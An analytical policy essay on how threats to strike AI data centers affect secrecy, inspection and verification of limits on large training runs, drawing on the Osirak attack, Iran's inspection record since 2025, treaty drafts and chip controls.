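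A government can also state its threat privately. This would tell the target where the limit is without humiliating it in public, but it would also make it easier for the government to back down. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither the channel nor the talks have any means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce the risk of accidental war. Officials could use the talks to state a threat privately and to offer the assurance it needs, such as a promise to limit their own projects in the same way. But the other side would have no reliable way to check that they had kept the promise.

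## How strike threats affect secrecy, protection and inspection

A government that wants to prove it has limited its AI projects has to show others where its chips are, how much power they draw and what they are running. An air force planning a strike would want much the same information. A threat to bomb data centers therefore makes it riskier for a government to share this information, even though sharing it could prevent an attack.

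States need enough transparency to tell whether a rival is complying, but the access that reassures them can also reveal weaknesses they could exploit in a later crisis. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this tradeoff for arms control in general, and Daley applies it to AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the tradeoff between transparency and security among the challenges of checking AI agreements.

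Some technologies make the problem worse than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them without anyone going inside. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to enter the building and may see trade secrets. Daley takes this comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, and puts AI data centers somewhere in between, because outsiders can see the building but have to go inside to learn what it is for.

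Most of the largest sites are public knowledge, so declaring them gives an attacker little new information. Inspections would also reveal the locations of smaller sites and which buildings house the work that a rival fears. They could also show how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites serve its armed forces. An honest government might worry less about a strike on its AI projects than about a war over something else, such as Taiwan, in which the enemy already had this information.

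Suppose a state keeps within the limits but admits no inspectors. Because its rivals are suspicious, there is a 10% chance that they attack, and because they would be guessing at targets, they would destroy 30% of its computing power, so the expected loss is 3%. If they had inspectors' reports to guide them, they would destroy 90%. Admitting inspectors would therefore reduce the expected loss only if it cut the chance of attack below about 3.3%. A government that had seen other countries bombed despite inspections would have reason to doubt that inspections would lower the chance that much.

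### What a threatened state might do

The simplest reaction to a strike threat is to leave some chips off the declaration. Even a government that means to comply might want a reserve that would survive an attack, and outsiders could not distinguish that reserve from preparations to cheat. Article X of the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbids members from hiding things from one another's satellites and other intelligence systems, or interfering with those systems. Non-members, which would be the most likely targets, would not have agreed to this.

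A state could also spread its training over many sites, which would give an attacker more to hit. Daley distinguishes this from the problem of finding a hidden cluster. If a developer divides a run among several companies or countries, inspectors may know about every site and still be unable to show that the sites are part of the same run, or who is responsible for it. A strike might also have to hit a country that didn't know what its data centers were doing. Dispersal slows training down, but it probably hinders both strikes and inspections more than any other reaction does.

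Burying a data center is much less practical. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. According to Epoch AI, large above-ground sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, so a comparable buried site might take 3 to 18 years. Its owners would also find it very hard to add ten times as many chips later. Inspectors could still enter with the owner's permission, but without it, outsiders would learn less than they can about an above-ground site from photographs of its rooftop cooling equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of such a project could frighten rivals, and they favor understandings not to build one.

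A cheaper reaction to strike threats would be to build next to homes and hospitals. This does little harm to verification, because inspectors can count chips in a city as easily as in a desert. But it protects the site by increasing the number of people a strike would kill, so it is the worst reaction for everyone who lives nearby.

Air defenses don't hide data centers either. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, though defenses might stop slower weapons, such as the drones that hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. A government that trusted its defenses would see less risk in telling others where its chips were. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be open about their data centers and leave them exposed to attack, but that exposure makes openness dangerous. They could answer that the owner of a well-defended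 data center can ignore the rules. So defenses may make a limit on training easier to verify but harder to enforce.

A threatened state may also turn inspectors away, sometimes with a plausible excuse. Iraq kept international inspectors out of its Osirak reactor for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, saying the building was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. An AI site might have no foreign staff to see what happened while inspectors were kept out.

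Finally, a state that expects an attack at a certain stage has a reason to get past that stage quickly. It could move chips from other work to the forbidden run and skip safety tests, which would leave inspectors less time to notice. Daley points out that a monitoring system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied. He wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

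### Does better computer security make bombing more likely?

Under MAIM, a company that keeps out every spy and hacker leaves its rivals with bombing as the only way to stop its project. If there are no inspections, it also deprives them of evidence that the project is harmless, which they could get only by spying.

This worry conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping models away from terrorists, because the defenses that stop a terrorist from stealing a model will often also stop a foreign government from sabotaging it.

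The argument that weak security can prevent a strike is strongest for a rival that would rather bomb a project than let it finish. If a rival is unwilling to go that far, better security would remove its chance to interfere, and the risk of conflict might fall. Nobody can be sure which kind of rival they face, and leaving models easy to steal would be a big risk to take for the sake of giving other countries an alternative to missiles. Companies would therefore do better to improve their security and have their government offer inspections to replace what rivals learned by spying.

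### Iraq after the Osirak attack

Israel's bombing of Osirak in June 1981 is the classic test of whether destroying one building stops a weapons program. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

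She adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain expertise, not to make plutonium for bombs. A USC Dornsife article quotes her study, which describes Iraq's efforts before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized".

The program that followed grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and eventually put him in charge of the program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) continued to report accurately on Osirak, although the program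 no longer depended on it. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the attack caused. Reiter thinks it goes too far to say that the weapons program began only afterwards, because in December 1979 Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb. The fear of Israel that drove him also existed before 1981. But Reiter agrees that the attack probably strengthened Saddam's commitment, and that it led Iraq to hide the work from inspectors.

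Reiter rejects Jeremy Tamsett's argument that the attack on Osirak succeeded. Tamsett argued that without a reactor to make plutonium, Iraq had to enrich uranium, and it still had no bomb by 1991. Reiter replies that Osirak would have produced little plutonium. Tamsett assumed 25 kilograms a year, but the Israelis estimated about 8, the Iraqis about 2 and the CIA about 1, and even a very sophisticated bomb needs 5 kilograms. To get enough for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods some 1,200 times in view of French technicians, and France would have stopped supplying fuel.

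Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route gives Tamsett some support, because it means the attack did hinder Iraq. Betts (2006), in *The Osirak Fallacy*, saw no evidence of delay and thought the attack might have accelerated the program. The disagreement is partly about which baseline to use. A strike can make each step toward a bomb harder and still bring the bomb closer if it leads the government to take many more steps.

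In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly, and wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The most successful attackers struck long before the threat was imminent, when their legal case was weakest.

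Braut-Hegghammer draws a tentative pattern from this small record. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may decide after an attack that rebuilding is too expensive, especially if nobody will sell it the parts. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has more reason to want a deterrent. Results vary for countries in between. She stresses that a strike may be counterproductive if nothing is done to address the target's own fears, and that it can give the rest of the world a false sense of security.

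### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

Unlike Iraq, Iran reacted by shutting most inspectors out. Much of the sequence below comes from a November 2026 IAEA report whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds that Iran has broken its inspection agreement. Iran tells the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. |
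| 13 June | Israel starts bombing on the day inspectors are due to visit the new plant. The United States joins on 22 June. |
| End of June | The IAEA withdraws all its inspectors for their safety. |
| 2 July | Iran's president signs a law that suspends cooperation with the agency. |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how inspections can resume. |
| 20 November | The board demands regular reports on Iran's uranium. Iran declares the Cairo agreement void. |
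| 28 February 2026 | A larger war begins. |
| September 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant. The board refers Iran to the UN Security Council. |
| 13 November 2026 | The agency reports that it still cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium. |

Before the first strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% needed for a bomb. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the fate of this stockpile has been uncertain since then, and that the 2026 war brought new attacks on nuclear sites. Nobody has ever inspected the new plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels, but the IAEA has not confirmed its location.

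Iran allowed some inspections at first. Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged sites but none of the damaged ones. A year later they had access only to Bushehr. The IAEA says its inspectors have been ready to return for many months, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

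The strikes were not the only cause. Iran had not cooperated fully on undeclared material since 2019, the agency pulled its own staff out in June 2025, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement on the day of the board's resolution, not in response to a new attack. But Iran now links inspections directly to the military threat. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran has told the IAEA inspections cannot resume until the American military threat is lifted. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has also said inspectors will not see the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions have been met.

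Gharibabadi's remarks appear in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, which also reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no sign in October 2026 that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. The attacks seem to have done lasting physical harm to the program, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about it. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium, though that is not evidence that it has. A government deciding whether to strike again would have to act despite uncertainty that its own earlier strikes had increased.

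### How far the comparison with AI holds

Both cases involved knowledge that bombs could not destroy, and the same is true of AI. Braut-Hegghammer's pattern may also apply to AI. A small country that had smuggled in all its chips and lost them in a strike would struggle to buy more, and might give up. The United States and China could rebuild, and an attack would give each a strong reason to do so somewhere better protected.

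In several ways, an AI project is harder to hide and restart than a nuclear one. Iraq mined some of its own uranium, imported more from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, and got centrifuge technology from West Germany, but a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips. The largest AI projects use hundreds of thousands of chips, far more than the 1,000 centrifuges Iraq planned to build in secret. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier developers need thousands of them.

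Chips also become outdated, while Iran's uranium will still be usable decades from now. If the computing power behind the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, a hidden stock of chips that could match the largest project today would have a twenty-fifth of the power needed to do so in two years. That would reassure a rival that mainly feared falling behind, but it would do little to reassure someone who feared that AI above a certain level would kill everyone, because better algorithms would meanwhile let the old chips train more capable models.

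In other ways, AI is harder to inspect than uranium. If inspectors return to Iran, they can look for 440 kilograms of uranium and weigh what they find. A completed training run leaves only a file and perhaps some records. If inspectors returned to a data center after a year without access, they could count the chips but could not tell what the chips had computed during that year, unless tamper-proof logs had kept running. Driving inspectors away would therefore do more lasting damage to an AI agreement than it has done in Iran.

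NIPP rejects the comparison, arguing that governments make a mistake when they treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, because it is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, energy and talent. This is a good objection to a treaty on AI in general, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, which need a great deal of hardware that inspectors can count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concentrates on that kind of AI development.

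### What inspectors could and could not prove

If the United States and China declared their large training runs, as in Daley's test case, inspectors might be able to show that a particular set of chips did what its owner declared. They could not prove that no other chips existed, that a dozen small runs were not parts of a large one, or that a permitted run would not produce a dangerous model. Daley accepts that "we will not prove the negative" and argues that an agreement needs only to let each side catch serious cheating by the other early enough to respond.

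Inspections may be hard to negotiate because fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes the first government more afraid. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because AI that can detect a forbidden training run from routine data can also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can also store today's data and analyze it with future tools.

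Daley does not discuss airstrikes, but they would make this cycle worse. A leak could then lead to the destruction of the country's data centers, not just the loss of a company's trade secrets. The governments would also disagree more about how much proof they needed before acting on a suspicion. The side that might be bombed would demand near certainty, while the side that feared extinction would want to act on slight evidence.

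Opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining doubt. During the Cold War, scientists knew that a country could in principle muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, though it would have been difficult to do this without leaving other signs. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favorable to cheating and said that any possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument about hidden data centers.

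Daley proposes milder penalties for a breach, such as tighter inspection or suspending mutual market access. Governments could use these on weaker evidence, since a mistake would do limited damage. But he assumes that neither side expects a small lead in AI to become permanent. If the leading country thought its lead could be decisive, it would have little reason to give anyone warning. MAIM is meant for that situation, since the threat of sabotage is supposed to make the leader accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. The Iranian case suggests that a threatened government may instead refuse inspections until the threat is gone.

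### Remote sites with open reporting

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want rivals to observe one another's sites and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments.

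Putting data centers in remote places would save lives if they were attacked, but it would also make the decision to attack easier, so a government that felt threatened would be reluctant to do it. Open reporting has a similar drawback. If a country identifies all its harmless data centers, an attacker can leave them alone, but it can also work out by elimination where to look for the rest. An honest country would lose little by reporting unless war broke out for another reason. Both measures suit countries that already expect not to fight, and might help them avoid a mistaken strike.

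### Immunity for inspected sites

States could promise not to attack any data center that admits inspectors. This would reward openness and make hiding the riskier choice. Similar protections for nuclear facilities have a poor record. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, or threats to attack them, violate the UN Charter and the agency's statute. But Israel bombed Osirak while Iraq was accepting inspections, and later attacked Iran on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan.

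A promise of immunity would be easier to believe if breaking it brought an automatic penalty. For example, an attacker might lose its supply of chips or its right to inspect the other side's data centers. Great powers could probably enforce this against each other. A small state, which needs the protection most, would have to rely on others to punish the attacker.

Immunity from strikes could also protect an owner who passed an inspection, then expelled the inspectors and started a forbidden training run before anyone decided that the protection had ended. To prevent this, the promise would have to lapse soon after monitoring stopped, allowing only a short period to rule out a power failure or a broken sensor. Continuous monitoring would limit the owner's head start to hours or days, while occasional visits might allow months.

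### Methods that reveal use without revealing secrets

Daley wants monitoring to have what he calls *filterability*. Inspectors should receive the answer to one question, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit, separately from all other information. The owner should also be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley notes that nobody has shown the approach would work across a whole agreement against a determined government.

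An AI inspector might protect a site's secrets better than a human one, who cannot forget what they saw. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that reads the code and commands at a site and reports only whether the owner is complying, though they call the idea speculative. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI, so they would probably have to build and test it together. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a draft by Cankaya that also seeks a way for adversaries who do not trust each other at all to check what is happening inside a data center.

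Governments could start testing these methods before they agree on any limits. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing techniques that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises among laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists.

These methods protect a company's secrets better than they protect its buildings. A rival that trusts the result of a check does not need to see the code, but someone still has to know where the chips are to be sure that the check covers all of them.

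### Inspectors from a neutral body

Under MIRI's Article X, the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the team's members, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Inspectors may report only information relevant to the treaty. These rules would prevent a rival from filling the team with its own spies or harassing a country with constant inspections.

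But the team reports to the treaty's Executive Council. In the later draft, the council's first members are the two countries best able to bomb a data center. Neutral inspectors would help more if they kept exact locations secret and told governments only whether they had found a violation. Governments might not accept this, because they would have to trust the inspectors' judgment on a matter they considered vital.

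Inspectors also need to know where to look, as Iraq showed. MIRI's draft relies heavily on members' intelligence services and on insiders, whom members must protect from retaliation and, if necessary, offer asylum. An engineer could report a secret cluster that satellites would miss. But employees might hesitate to come forward if they thought this would lead to an airstrike on their colleagues. More of them would probably speak under a treaty with milder penalties.

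### Controls on chips

Strike threats would encourage less hiding if governments knew where every advanced chip was from the day it left the factory. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking sales, building location checks into chips and confirming that owners have scrapped their old ones. These measures work best if they begin before anyone threatens a strike, because chips that have already disappeared are much harder to find.

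Controls on chips do not remove the conflict between allowing inspection and protecting against attack. Location checks that gave each chip's exact address would produce a target list, so checks that confirmed only that a chip was still in a permitted country would be easier to accept. Scher and colleagues want to go further and gather the chips into monitored buildings. This would reduce the number of sites inspectors have to visit, but also the number an attacker has to hit.

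Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention an off-switch that rivals control jointly, which might make a strike unnecessary. Either government could then stop a suspicious run without a strike and let it resume if the suspicion proved wrong. Owners would have to accept that a foreign government could shut down their data centers, and would want some assurance that it would not do so in a trade dispute.
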